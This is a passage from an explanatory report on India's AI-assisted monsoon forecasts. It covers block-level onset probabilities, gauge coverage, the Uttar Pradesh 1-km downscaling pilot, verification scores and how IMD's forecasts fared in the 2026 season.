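| **16–30 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean absolute error | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

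Up to 15 days ahead, both models were far better than the historical average. Beyond that, AIFS was worse than the average on all three measures, while NeuralGCM had a smaller error and fewer misses but slightly more false alarms. Predicting a long dry spell over central India is evidently easier than predicting the date rain will resume in each part of it.

If IMD's four-day figure is a mean absolute error, it would be larger than either model's error up to 15 days ahead in 2025 and smaller than either model's error at 16 to 30 days. The comparison is rough because it rests on one season and on grid cells much larger than a block.

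In 2025, the blended forecast improved on climatology's Brier score and ranked probability score by about 20 percent, and its AUC was 20 points higher. Aitken and colleagues say the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year. Its skill relative to climatology was higher because the unusual season made climatology much less accurate.

The evaluation also left out part of the season. It included none of the seven cells where onset came before the first forecast, which left at most 21 of the 28. The team also excluded the late forecasts in five more cells, and the paper does not make clear whether those cells had earlier forecasts. If they did not, only 16 cells remained.

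The seven missing cells were places where lasting rain came early. The blend's 2025 score therefore mostly reflects how well it handled the pause, and shows little about whether it could have warned farmers of the early start. The score also excludes archived forecasts that the programme never sent to farmers. If the team's reviewers held back forecasts they distrusted, the score would be slightly better than the model's score on all its forecasts.

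During the season, the team had also planned to report how often onset fell within the forecast's most likely period. That period was usually two weeks long, or one week if a single week had more than a 65 percent chance. Aitken and colleagues' evaluation instead uses the Brier score, the ranked probability score and AUC. Those are better tests of probabilities, but the simpler figure would have shown farmers how often the message on their phone was right.

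## Can a four-week forecast tell one block from the next?

Forecasts made several weeks ahead can indicate whether the monsoon will reach a region early or late, but not which of two neighbouring blocks will get its rain first. IMD's 2026 system still gives each block its own probabilities. These probabilities can differ between neighbouring blocks because their rainfall histories differ, even if the models predict the same weather for both.

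IMD's language suggests more detail than that. It describes both new products as "hyperlocal", according to Rediff. Singh told the launch press conference that IMD was "virtually charting out the itinerary of the monsoon", Informist reported.

### Blocks and grid cells

India covers about 3.29 million square kilometres. Dividing that by roughly 7,200 blocks gives an average of some 460 square kilometres, a square about 21 km wide. Real blocks vary a lot around that average, but most are tiny next to the cells used in the 2025 programme. The sizes below are for central India:

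| Unit | Approximate width | Approximate area | Average blocks inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average block | 21 km | 460 sq km | 1 |
| AIFS grid cell (0.25°) | 27 km | 720 sq km | 1.6 |
| Cell of the 2025 forecasts (2°) | 210 km | 46,000 sq km | 100 |
| NeuralGCM grid cell (2.8°) | 300 km | 90,000 sq km | 200 |
| Cell of the benchmark tests (4°) | 430 km | 183,000 sq km | 400 |

In 2025, farmers across an area the size of about 100 blocks therefore received the same set of probabilities. NeuralGCM's own cells cover nearly twice that area. Aitken and colleagues converted its output to the 2° grid, which made it easier to combine with AIFS but added no detail.

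AIFS has a much finer grid, with cells not much larger than a block, but that doesn't guarantee fine detail weeks ahead. A model trained to keep its average error low tends to smooth out whatever it cannot predict, so by week three its neighbouring cells may differ for reasons that have little to do with the coming weather.

### What models can predict weeks ahead

Small weather features become unpredictable sooner than large ones. Forecasters can predict a single thunderstorm a few hours ahead, and a weather system hundreds of kilometres across several days ahead. Nobody can say three weeks ahead which block a storm will hit.

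Masiwal and colleagues describe the monsoon's arrival as a shift of the whole region from a dry state to a wet one, which makes it more predictable than a single storm. Their onset measure also averages rain over five days and a large grid cell, which removes much of the randomness of individual storms.

Averaging rainfall over many blocks cancels much of the local variation. Suppose each block's five-day rainfall has a part common to the whole 2° cell and a random local part with a standard deviation of 30 mm. If the local parts of 100 blocks were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 3 mm (30 divided by the square root of 100). Neighbouring blocks share storms, so the real reduction is smaller. If the cell behaved like 25 independent patches, the standard deviation would be 6 mm. A model that predicts the common part well could therefore be accurate for the cell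 and still be off by 30 mm or more in many of its blocks.

The cluster method of dating the monsoon, described earlier, relies on a similar distinction. The version in *Prediction and Predictability of the Wet-Season Rainfall over Southeast India* (2026) subtracts each place's average daily rain for the year from each day's rain and keeps a running total of the differences. The total falls through the dry season and climbs once the rains begin, so its lowest point marks the local onset. The first large cluster forms in the northeast and spreads west, while a separate one grows north over the peninsula, until the two cover the country.

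Deccan Chronicle reports that such a method is meant to distinguish passing local rain from the arrival of the larger monsoon system. A block can have its local onset while still disconnected from the large cluster. The timing of that early rain probably depends on local storms, whereas the cluster grows through the kind of large-scale change that a model has some chance of predicting weeks ahead.

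Forecasts of the large-scale change could still improve. Masiwal and colleagues note that distant sea temperatures, snow cover and the state of the land all influence the onset, and that current AI models represent these poorly or not at all. AIFS doesn't use sea surface temperature. NeuralGCM requires it as an input, but the team gave the model the average for the time of year, so an unusually warm Indian Ocean could affect the forecast only through the starting state of the atmosphere. Better ocean data might make the forecast more accurate for a whole region, but would do little to show how the onset differs between neighbouring blocks.

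### Why neighbouring blocks can get different forecasts

IMD has not published how its 2026 system turns forecasts on model grids into forecasts for blocks. SuperKalam's digest suggests that the finer scale comes from blending the models with past weather records. This sounds like a form of downscaling, which uses local data to turn a coarse forecast into a finer one.

Two blocks can get different forecasts because of their local histories alone. Suppose block A is on the rainy side of a range of hills and block B is on the other side. In past years when the rains had not begun by mid-June, they began the following week 30 percent of the time in A and 20 percent in B. The models now predict a wet week for the whole area, which triples the odds of onset in both blocks. The forecast rises to 56 percent for A and 43 percent for B.

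That 13-point gap comes entirely from historical data. If the models had predicted a dry week and cut both blocks' odds by two-thirds, A would still have the higher probability, at 12.5 percent to B's roughly 8 percent. This method gives A the higher probability for that week every year, even in years when the rain reaches B first.

Rainfall thresholds can have the same effect. If a typical wet spell brings 40 mm to A and 30 mm to B, and the forecast is 35 mm for both, it counts as a possible onset only in B.

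Knowing about such differences would help a farmer who has just moved from A to B, where the rains usually start later. But farmers who have lived in B all their lives probably know this already, and they can't learn from the forecast whether the rains will be unusually early or late in B compared with A this year.

IMD's 2014 block forecasts came more directly from the models, with a correction for altitude. Kumar and colleagues found that rainfall forecasts were good on a 0.25° grid except over islands and high mountains, and concluded that skill would change little at finer scales, down to the block level.

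This result is of little use for judging four-week forecasts. The 2014 forecasts were made only days ahead, and a 0.25° cell is only slightly wider than an average block, so little skill could be lost in going from one to the other. Even then, the models were much better at predicting whether it would rain than how much, and the onset definition depends on the amount. At best, 90 percent of the yes-or-no forecasts were right. On a scale where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect, the highest score was 0.44 for rain or no rain and 0.18 for the amount.

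### How much onset varies within a cell

A forecast for a large cell works well if the rains start at about the same time throughout it. To check this, Masiwal and colleagues used finer rainfall data to calculate the spread of onset dates inside each 4° cell. Within the monsoon core zone, most of the variation was in the northwestern cells.

IMD's normal dates show roughly how much the monsoon's arrival can vary within one forecast cell. The monsoon takes four days to get from Nagpur to Bhopal, about 290 km away, and 15 days to cover the 440 km from Mumbai to Ahmedabad. At those speeds it would cross a 2° cell in about three days in central India and about a week in the west. One forecast for a whole western cell could be right on average but several days out at either edge.

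Onset dates, however, usually differ very little between neighbouring blocks. At the same speeds, the monsoon crosses an average block in about seven hours in central India and 17 hours in the west. If onset dates have a standard deviation of seven days, a 17-hour shift changes the chance of onset in any given week by at most about two percentage points. IMD's stated error of about four days is more than five times that shift.

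In a single year, neighbouring blocks can differ by much more. If one gets 42 mm in five days and the next gets 36 mm, and both have a threshold of 40 mm, onset in the second block is delayed until another wet spell, perhaps two weeks later. So where hills don't create a lasting contrast, the predictable differences between neighbours are mostly too small to matter, and the large ones depend on storms whose locations no model can predict weeks ahead.

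The Chicago-led team left out areas where this variation was large. Aitken and colleagues list it among the factors they used to select the 32 cells. It was also one reason they forecast by the week, since a forecast for a particular day would have been misleading if onset dates within a cell differed by several days. They leave forecasts on a grid finer than 2° to future work.

IMD, by contrast, included most of Rajasthan, in the northwest. Smaller units could help there if the same places get their rain late every year, because each block's history would then show the pattern, but they would help much less if the late places change from year to year. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that onset dates in most of the northwest do not vary together over large areas, which suggests that chance plays a considerable part in which places are late.

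### The rain gauges behind a block forecast

A block forecast needs local rainfall records twice, first to work out the block's history and later to check whether the forecast was right.

India's long records are too sparse for the first task in many blocks. Masiwal and colleagues used an IMD dataset that goes back to 1901 and uses the same 1,380 stations throughout, or about one for every five blocks. Its cells are 1° wide, so each covers about 25 average-sized blocks. IMD also has a 0.25° version, but they avoided it because its set of stations changed over time. Other researchers had traced false trends, and a sudden jump in extreme rainfall in the mid-1970s, to those changes. For most blocks, a century-long rainfall record must therefore come partly from gauges in other blocks.

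The India Meteorological Department (IMD) began monitoring rainfall by district in 1992, with about 2,000 gauges. By July 2025 it had more than 6,700 gauges and produced statistics for 738 districts, according to its *Launch of Block-Wise Rainfall Monitoring Scheme (BRMS)* (2025). The new scheme reports rainfall in real time for 7,200 blocks, which IMD calls a tenfold increase in spatial resolution.

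Moving from districts to blocks increased the number of areas tenfold, but the release announces no similar increase in gauges. The network had about nine gauges per district but has fewer than one per block. Even if every gauge were in a different block, about 500 blocks would have none, and their figures would have to come from gauges elsewhere. IMD planned to expand the network to about 10,300 stations in 2026, or 1.4 per block.

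A single rain gauge is a weak basis for dating the monsoon's onset. A storm can soak the gauge and miss farms 10 km away, and under the Moron–Robertson definition a few millimetres of rain can move the date by weeks. Some of a block forecast's apparent errors and successes will therefore be due to errors in the rainfall record.

The block scheme started a month after the monsoon had covered the whole country in 2025, so 2026 was the first season in which it could follow the onset in each block as it happened. IMD could use that season to test whether the forecasts distinguish between neighbouring blocks. For each adjacent pair with different probabilities, it could check which block got lasting rain first, and whether the forecast picked that block more often than a choice based on the two blocks' histories would. Without this comparison, a good average score for 3,196 blocks would show only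 that the forecast works for regions.

### Why fewer than half of the blocks have a forecast

SuperKalam gives the shortage of observations as the main reason the forecast doesn't cover all of India, and the gauge figures make this plausible. Without enough gauges, IMD can neither estimate a block's normal onset well nor correct a model's errors there.

The value of an onset forecast also varies by region, so gauges can't be the whole explanation. Tamil Nadu, in the far southeast, gets more rain from October to December than during the southwest monsoon, so a June onset matters less to its farmers. In the far south and the northeast, the monsoon arrives so early that a forecast first issued in mid or late May would give little warning. IMD has not cited either reason.

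Predictability doesn't explain the boundary well. In the benchmark, probability forecasts were generally most skilful in the core zone and just to its south and west, and less skilful to the north and east, but IMD covers states well to the north and east, such as Punjab and West Bengal. Its own models may do better there, but it has published no regional scores.

### The case for issuing forecasts by block

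Blocks are still a sensible unit for publishing a forecast, because farmers know which block they live in but not which 2° grid cell. The edge of a cell can also run through the middle of a district.

Much of India's farm advice is already organized by block. IMD's field offices were writing experimental advice for 2,127 blocks by early 2020, and IMD now lists its farm-weather bulletins by block (India Meteorological Department, 2026). People who look up an IMD forecast can select their state, district, block and village council, according to the Ministry of Earth Sciences. In January 2026, IMD launched SANKALP, a platform that combines past weather, current readings and forecasts into advice for each block, and KALP, a tool that offers forecasts and crop advice for a village or even a field (India Meteorological Department, 2026). Advisers would have to convert an onset forecast issued for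 any other unit before they could use it alongside this advice.

Issuing forecasts by block also lets IMD add local detail without changing the format as the rains approach. Four weeks ahead, the forecasts for 100 blocks may be nearly the same apart from the blocks' histories, but a few days ahead, finer models and recent gauge readings can start to show real differences between them.

The map looks equally detailed however far ahead the forecast is, so a farmer who sees 56 percent for one block and 43 percent for the next could easily conclude that rain is heading for the first. IMD could prevent this by publishing each block's usual probability for the same week next to the forecast. If the usual figures were 30 and 20 percent, the farmer would see that the outlook had improved in both blocks and that the first usually has the higher chance in that week.

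## How does the Uttar Pradesh pilot forecast rain on a 1-km grid?

The pilot uses AI downscaling to add local detail to a weather model's forecast, which is on a much coarser grid. The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting, which built the pilot, has not published the method or any accuracy scores. Although the system gives a value for each 1-km square, rain is probably predictable only over much larger areas.

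Uttar Pradesh covers about 241,000 square kilometres, so the 1-km grid has about 241,000 cells. If the pilot gives a rainfall figure for every hour of the ten days in each cell, a single forecast contains about 58 million figures.

The pilot's main addition is a finer grid, since the India Meteorological Department (IMD) already issued local forecasts for the state. The department's *Block Level Forecast for Uttar Pradesh* (2026) gives each block's rainfall, temperature, humidity and wind for the next five days. IMD's Mausamgram website gives forecasts for individual villages. According to the Ministry of Earth Sciences, these are hourly for the first 36 hours, three-hourly up to five days and six-hourly up to ten. A website can provide a village forecast without a village-sized grid by showing the value for the larger grid cell that contains the village.

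### The state's rain gauges

IMD chose Uttar Pradesh for its dense network of instruments, most of them recent. In January 2022, large districts such as Agra and Aligarh each had one working automatic weather station (Ministry of Earth Sciences list, 2022). In October 2023, the state's relief department ordered 450 automatic weather stations and 2,000 automatic rain gauges (Drishti IAS, *450 Automatic Weather Stations will be Built in Uttar Pradesh*, 2023). In June 2026, the chief minister said the state now had all of them (Prokerala, *Regional Meteorological Centre will scientifically advance the vision of Viksit Bharat*).

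Uttar Pradesh has one instrument for every 98 square kilometres, if each stands at a separate site. That is about five times the density of IMD's national network, which has about 6,700 gauges, or one for every 490 square kilometres. But 99 percent of the pilot's cells still contain no instrument, and a typical cell is four or five kilometres from the nearest one.

The records are also short. The state wanted the new stations working by the 2024 monsoon, so they had recorded at most two monsoons when the pilot began. Two seasons include few of the rare, very heavy storms that an AI system most needs to learn from. The centre may have added older gauge records or satellite data, but it has not said so.

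### The missing parent model

Ravichandran said the system combines data from gauges, weather stations, satellites and radar, then uses AI-based downscaling to forecast up to ten days ahead, Agronom.info reports. This description leaves out the "parent" weather model, whose forecast the AI refines. The system needs this model to forecast next week's rain because the instruments only measure rain that is falling now.

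The ministry runs several models that could be the parent:

| Possible parent | Type | Grid spacing | 1-km cells in one parent cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithuna Forecast System, regional version | Physics-based | 4 km | 16 |
| Bharat Forecast System | Physics-based | 6 km | 36 |
| Mithuna Forecast System, global version | Physics-based | 12 km | 144 |
| Pangu-Weather, GraphCast or FourCastNet | AI | About 25 km | 625 |

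The pilot more likely refines forecasts from the Mithuna Forecast System than from the Bharat Forecast System. Mithuna is the centre's own model and simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together. In December 2025 the Ministry of Earth Sciences told parliament that the centre was already using AI to refine Mithuna's output from 12 and 4 km to "hyperlocal scales". The pilot probably uses the global version, since it forecasts rain up to ten days ahead and regional models usually run only a few days ahead. Bharat would also suit the pilot because it has the same ten-day range, and the ministry says its 6-km grid is fine enough for forecasts for a village council or a cluster of them.

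As a rule of thumb, a physics-based model realistically reproduces only features that are at least six to eight grid cells across. That is 36 to 48 km for the Bharat Forecast System and 72 to 96 km for Mithuna's global version, so the downscaling has to supply more of the detail than the grid spacings suggest.

The alternative would be to run a physics-based model at 1 km. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of cells and requires time steps half as long, so the model needs about eight times as much computing. Over the same area, going from 6 km to 1 km would take about 216 times as much computing, and going from 12 km to 1 km about 1,728 times. A trained neural network can add detail to a coarse forecast in seconds or minutes.

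### How a neural network learns to add detail

Downscaling a forecast with AI usually works like this:

1. Researchers collect pairs of maps from past days. One map in each pair is the parent model's coarse forecast, and the other shows the rain that fell, on a fine grid.
2. They give the neural network the coarse map, often with fixed information such as the height of the land, and it produces a fine map.
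3. They compare this with the observed map and adjust the network to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times.
4. In daily use, the network receives a new coarse forecast and produces a fine map of rain that has not yet fallen.

UT-MeteoGAN, a system from the University of Texas at Austin, closely resembles the pilot. Singh, Sudharsan and colleagues trained it on GraphCast forecasts with 25-km cells and six-hour averages, paired with hourly US rainfall data on a 1-km grid. The network turns each coarse rainfall value into about 3,750 fine ones (625 cells for each of six hours). Its forecasts run for 36 hours, compared with ten days for the pilot. One of the researchers works at the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. The ministry's own 300-metre tool, which it tested on maps of observed rain around Delhi, is called meteoGAN, but the ministry has not said whether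 it is related to UT-MeteoGAN.

A network can add reliable detail where local rainfall follows a lasting pattern. In the Western Ghats, for example, moist sea winds rise over the mountains and drop much more rain on one side than the other, so terrain is a strong guide to where the rain will fall. Uttar Pradesh's gauges make it a good place to train and check a 1-km forecast, but most of the state is a flat river plain, so terrain helps little in predicting which square kilometre will be wettest.

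### One best estimate or many possible maps

The simplest networks produce one map, adjusted to make the average squared error as small as possible. This tends to smooth out heavy rain.

Suppose a storm will drop 80 mm on one of four cells and leave the others dry, and nothing in the coarse forecast shows which cell it will hit. The network could pick a cell at random, or it could spread the rain evenly and predict 20 mm in all four:

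| Forecast | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 mm in one cell, chosen at random | 2,400 on average | 49 mm |
| 20 mm in every cell | 1,200 | 35 mm |

The even forecast scores far better, although its 20 mm is wrong in every cell. A network trained on this score will learn to predict moderate rain over a wide area, which hides both the risk that a field floods and the chance that it stays dry.

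Generative networks produce many maps, each a plausible version of the coming rain. In the example, each cell would get 80 mm in a quarter of the maps and no rain in the rest, so a farmer could learn that the field had a 25 percent chance of a downpour. Averaging the maps would again give the misleading figure of 20 mm.

Two kinds of generative network are common. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one that makes rainfall maps and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a realistic rainfall map remains.

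*A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (Harris, McRae and colleagues, 2022) found that a generative method outperformed several existing approaches and predicted even the most extreme rain in the data well. Singh, Papalexiou and colleagues compared both generative kinds with a single-estimate network, using each to make rainfall maps 8 and 16 times finer. The single-estimate network was stable but smoothed out the extremes, while the generative ones captured the variability of rain better. Going from Mithuna's 12-km grid to 1 km is a 12-fold step, between the two they tested.

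The pilot may use a GAN. In its December 2025 answer, the ministry listed GANs among the methods the centre used to refine Mithuna's forecasts. In its February 2026 answer, it mentioned both GANs and convolutional neural networks, a broader family that includes many systems that produce a single estimate. The ministry did not mention the Uttar Pradesh pilot in either answer. Officials have not said whether the pilot produces one map or many, so it is unclear whether it could give farmers the probability of heavy rain as well as an amount.

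### Results from a similar system

The most detailed recent evidence for India comes from a different system with no known link to the pilot. Its developers include scientists from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, IMD and the chip company Nvidia.

*PrecipCorrDiff* (Kumar, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to refine IMD's daily rainfall maps from 0.25° cells to 0.0625° cells, which are about 7 km across. IMD's head, Mohapatra, is a co-author.

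The team had first tried a GAN, which produced realistic-looking maps but consistently underestimated rainfall, especially heavy rain. If the Uttar Pradesh pilot uses a GAN, its developers would need to check for the same fault.

The newer system first uses one network to make a single smooth estimate of the rain. A diffusion model then generates the local differences from that estimate eight times, producing eight possible maps. Finally, the system rescales each map so that its average matches the coarse map the system started from.

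The researchers compared the results with rain-gauge readings from the monsoons of 2014 to 2018. A perfect score on each measure is 1:

| Median score | Earlier GAN | Diffusion system |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable threat score (detecting rain, adjusted for lucky hits) | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Fractions skill score (rain in about the right place) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Kling–Gupta efficiency (correlation, variability and average amount) | 0.27 | 0.59 |

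Most of the improvement came from more accurate rainfall amounts, and the gain in locating rain was small. The abstract describes the bias as near zero in four regions, but the national comparison still showed consistent overestimates of rain.

Training a network to pay more attention to heavy rain can also cause errors. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier Indian system that improved its heavy-rain scores this way but greatly overestimated how long wet spells lasted. That would be a serious fault for a farmer waiting for a dry day to spray crops.

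These results are weak evidence of how accurate the pilot is, because the diffusion system added detail to rain that gauges had already measured, while the pilot works from a forecast that may be wrong. If its parent model predicts 30 mm over an area that gets 10 mm, rescaling the fine map to match the parent would preserve the error. A network trained on past forecasts can correct mistakes that the parent makes regularly, but not a one-off error such as a storm forecast in the wrong district.

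### How the observations err

Outlook Business reports that the pilot uses data from automatic rain gauges, automatic weather stations, Doppler radar and satellite rainfall estimates. Each source has different weaknesses, and errors in the observations used for training can cause errors in the forecast.

A rain gauge measures rain directly, but only over an opening about 20 cm wide. Wind blows drops past it, leaves can block it, and many automatic gauges record too little in very heavy rain. Even a perfect reading may not match the average over the surrounding square kilometre. Weather stations have the same problems when they measure rain, but their temperature, humidity and wind readings can help a model describe the current weather.

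Radar fills in the gaps between gauges, but it measures the strength of the echo from raindrops and has to convert this to a rainfall rate. A standard formula is

Z = 200 R^1.6

where Z is the strength of the echo and R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. Large drops reflect far more strongly than small ones. If a storm's drops are large enough to double the echo at the same rainfall rate, the formula overestimates the rain by 54 percent.

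Over much of a radar's range, its data are coarser than the pilot's 1-km grid because the beam widens with distance. A typical beam is about 1° wide, so it is 1 km across at 57 km from the radar and more than 4 km across at 250 km. Because the Earth curves away beneath it, a beam tilted up by half a degree is also almost 6 km above the ground at 250 km, where it can miss what happens to the rain as it falls.

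The state government is adding five radars of its own. By October 2026, it had installed two in the east, at Azamgarh and Varanasi, while work continued at Lucknow, Jhansi and Aligarh, according to Prokerala's *Doppler Radars to provide advance warnings of storms and extremely heavy rainfall*.

Satellites cover the whole state, but they estimate rain indirectly. Infrared instruments measure cloud-top temperature, and a high, cold cloud may produce little rain while a lower one produces a lot. Microwave instruments detect rain more directly but pass over a given place only now and then. Widely used satellite rainfall products have grid cells 5 to 10 km across.

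Combining the sources helps, for example by using gauges to correct radar. But fresh observations mainly improve the first hours of a forecast. By day ten, observations help mostly because the network learned from those of past seasons.

### Does a 1-km grid mean 1-km accuracy?

According to Outlook Business, IMD says that combining AI with modern sensors "enables 1km-grid accuracy". No published evidence supports this for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Individual storms can be predicted only hours ahead, so beyond the first day the finest details on the map mostly show one possible pattern of rain.

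Those details can still be useful. A forecast of 30 mm across a 12-km cell doesn't show whether every field will get about 30 mm or a few will get 100 mm. A good generative network can show how uneven the rain is likely to be, even if it can't predict which fields will get the most.

Testing such a forecast cell by cell creates a problem called the double penalty. Suppose the pilot predicts a storm of the right size at the right time, but 2 km too far east. The cell that got the storm counts as a miss, and the cell where the pilot predicted it counts as a false alarm. A forecast of no storm would be penalized only for the miss, so it would score better despite being less useful.

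This can make a more realistic system look worse. *Wasserstein GAN-Based Precipitation Downscaling with Optimal Transport for Enhancing Perceptual Realism* (2025) reports that a GAN produced realistic fine-scale rain but scored slightly lower on conventional measures than a network trained to minimise squared error.

Neighbourhood scores avoid the problem by asking whether the forecast put about the right amount of rainy area near each place. The fractions skill score does this in three steps. It first marks each cell as wet or dry, using a chosen amount of rain. Around every cell, it then works out what fraction of a surrounding square was wet in the forecast (F) and in reality (O). Finally, it compares the fractions over the whole map:

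FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no match. For a storm that fills one 1-km cell and is d km too far east, the formula reduces to 1 − d/n, where n is the width of the square in kilometres, or to zero if d is larger than n:

| Width of square | Storm 2 km off | Storm 20 km off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 | 0 |
| 5 km | 0.60 | 0 |
| 11 km | 0.82 | 0 |
| 25 km | 0.92 | 0.20 |
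| 51 km | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Meteorologists often consider a forecast useful if it scores above about 0.5. By that standard, a forecast that misplaces such storms by 20 km is useful only for areas more than 40 km wide, no matter how fine its grid is.

The width of the square therefore matters as much as the score. Kumar and colleagues describe using squares five cells wide, or roughly 35 km, and counting a cell as wet if it gets at least 0.5 mm of rain a day. If their published score of 0.86 uses the same settings, it shows that the system put light rain in roughly the right area, but not that it could place a downpour within a few kilometres.

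### Tests and plans for other states

Neither IMD nor the centre has published an evaluation of the pilot's forecasts. The closest figure is from December 2025, when the ministry said in its answer that AI techniques had improved the skill of medium-range forecasts of rainfall totals by "up to 20-30%". That figure covers the ministry's AI work in general and predates the pilot.

The ministry reports this improvement as a reduction in root-mean-square error, but a network can also reduce that error by smoothing its output. In the four-cell example, spreading the storm evenly cut the error by 29 percent without adding any information about where the rain would fall. The improvement may be real, but confirming it would require a neighbourhood score or a separate check on heavy rain.

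A useful test would compare the pilot with its parent model's forecast, smoothly interpolated to the same 1-km grid. *RainShift* (2025), a benchmark for rainfall downscaling in different parts of the world, includes a simple baseline of this kind. The centre could run the test separately for each day of the forecast, using gauges kept out of the training data. If the pilot did no better than interpolation on day seven, the detail added by the AI would not be making that day's forecast more accurate.

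No public report shows that the pilot had spread to another state by early December 2026. Officials have made expansion depend on other states installing more instruments. The centre would probably also have to retrain and retest its neural network before using it in states such as Himachal Pradesh or Maharashtra, because a network trained on the plains of Uttar Pradesh has learned little about rain on a Himalayan slope or a coast.

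## What happened in the 2026 monsoon season?

The monsoon reached Kerala on 4 June 2026, nine days later than IMD had forecast. It advanced slowly through June, and the season ended with 12.6 percent less rain than average. IMD has published no results for its new block-level forecasts, so there is no public evidence of how well they predicted the slow advance.

IMD issued three separate forecasts of the 2026 monsoon, made by different methods:

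| Forecast | Method | What IMD forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset over Kerala | Statistical model | 26 May, give or take four days | 4 June |
| Rainfall for the season | Several climate models combined | 92% of average, later cut to 90% | 87.4% |
| Monsoon's arrival in 3,196 blocks | AI, physics-based models and past rainfall | Weekly probabilities | No published results |

### The missed Kerala date

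IMD issued its forecast of the monsoon's arrival date in Kerala on 15 May. The next day, the monsoon reached the Nicobar Islands and part of the Andaman Islands, about six days earlier than normal, according to IMD's *Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). IMD had found from past years that an early arrival there is little guide to when the monsoon will reach Kerala. The monsoon advanced slowly across the surrounding seas for the rest of May and had not reached Kerala by 30 May, the last day within the forecast's four-day margin.

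By then IMD had changed its forecast. On 29 May it expected onset over Kerala within the next week, according to Informist's *Monsoon Forecast IMD sees India 2026 southwest monsoon below normal* (2026). The monsoon arrived within that week, on 4 June, when it covered all of Kerala and the Lakshadweep islands and entered parts of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, as Sangomla (2026) reports in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño*.

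The original forecast's nine-day error was the largest since IMD began these forecasts in 2005. Forecasting the normal date, 1 June, would have been only three days off. IMD's forecasts are still more accurate on average, however. Adding 2026 to the fifteen years examined earlier raises their average error from 2.6 to 3.0 days, compared with 4.25 days for a forecast of 1 June every year.

IMD acknowledged the error in its end-of-season statement. According to *south west monsoon updates*, a page on the government information site Vikaspedia, IMD described the forecast as eight days early, although 26 May to 4 June is nine days.

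The missed Kerala date almost certainly came from the yearly statistical model, not from the AI system. IMD issued the date in mid-May with the same four-day margin as in earlier years. The AI system, launched three days earlier, covers no blocks in Kerala, and no source suggests that IMD used AI for this date.

### A slow June and a fast finish

The monsoon's progress after Kerala was uneven. The dates below come from the newsletter, from press releases listed by the India Meteorological Department and, for 9 July, from Vikaspedia:

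| Date | Area the monsoon had reached |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Kerala and parts of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu |
| 9 June | All the northeastern states, and part of northern West Bengal |
| 12 June | More of West Bengal and Bihar |
| 30 June | All of southern, eastern and northeastern India, many parts of central India, and some of the northwest |
| 9 July | The whole country |

The monsoon's advance nearly stopped in mid-June. On 11 June, two senior IMD officials blamed western disturbances, weather systems that cross northern India from the west, according to Reuters' *India monsoon slows; below-average rain seen over next two weeks* (2026). They are most common in winter, but IMD's newsletter lists four in June 2026, which together were active on 26 of 30 days.

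June 2026 also had no low-pressure systems, compared with about three in a normal June. Low-pressure areas that form in the Bay of Bengal and move inland bring central India much of its rain. G. P. Sharma of Skymet, a private forecasting company, had warned on 5 June that the lack of a strong system in the bay could slow the monsoon over central India and the interior of the peninsula.

The monsoon reached Kerala three days late and fell much further behind on its way north. It reached parts of Uttar Pradesh only around 30 June, although it normally reaches Delhi, which is further along its usual path, on 27 June. Eastern Uttar Pradesh had 14 days of heatwave in June, according to the India Meteorological Department. The monsoon then crossed the rest of the northwest in little more than a week and covered the whole country just one day later than normal.

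That delay occurred in the area and weeks that IMD's block-level forecast was designed to cover. A farmer in central India who added the usual interval to the Kerala onset date would have expected the rain too early, as in 2025.

### Rainfall and El Niño

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific that tends to weaken the Indian monsoon, to develop during the season. At the end of August, IMD's *Monthly Outlook for Rainfall and Temperature during September 2026* (2026) forecast that El Niño would strengthen further in the following months.

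IMD's rainfall forecasts did better than its forecast of the monsoon's arrival date in Kerala. On 13 April it forecast 92 percent of average rainfall for June to September. On 29 May it lowered this to 90 percent, with a model error of four points either way (India Meteorological Department, 2026). The country got 12.6 percent less rain than average, according to Business Standard's *El Nino impact* (2026). That total, 87.4 percent of average, is within the May forecast's range of 86 to 94 percent. It is also just within the April forecast's range, assuming the five-point error that IMD normally gives that month.

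IMD had also given a 60 percent chance of a "deficient" season, meaning rainfall below 90 percent of average, and the season was deficient. Total rainfall was the fourth-lowest since 2001, according to Hindustan Times' *Southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit, fourth-lowest rainfall since 2001* (2026).

The forecasts for shorter periods were right about June and the second half of the season but wrong about July:

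| Period | IMD's forecast (% of average) | Actual rainfall (% of average) |
|---|---|---|
| June | Below 92 | 65 |
| July | Below normal | 101 |
| August | Below 94 for August and September together | 84 |
| September | Same forecast as August | 92 |

The actual figures are from Vikaspedia. The July forecast is from Dayanidhi (2026), in *Daily weather tracker*, and the August and September forecast is from the India Meteorological Department's *Outlook for the Rainfall during Second Half of the SW Monsoon Season* (2026). The newsletter gives a lower figure for June, 60 percent of average, and ranks it as the fifth-driest June since 1901. The later figure probably includes readings that reached IMD after the month ended. Anyone who forecast a dry month every time because of El Niño would have had the same record, so these results show less skill than they seem to.

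El Niño alone doesn't explain the season's pattern. The government told parliament in August that only seven of the 16 El Niño years since 1950 brought below-normal monsoon rain, and that the link is strongest late in the season, particularly in September (IANS, *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon*, 2026). But in 2026 June had by far the largest shortfall, and the newsletter attributes much of it to the lack of low-pressure systems. These became frequent later, and the season had 77 days with a low-pressure system, compared with a normal 57. August and September were still drier than average.

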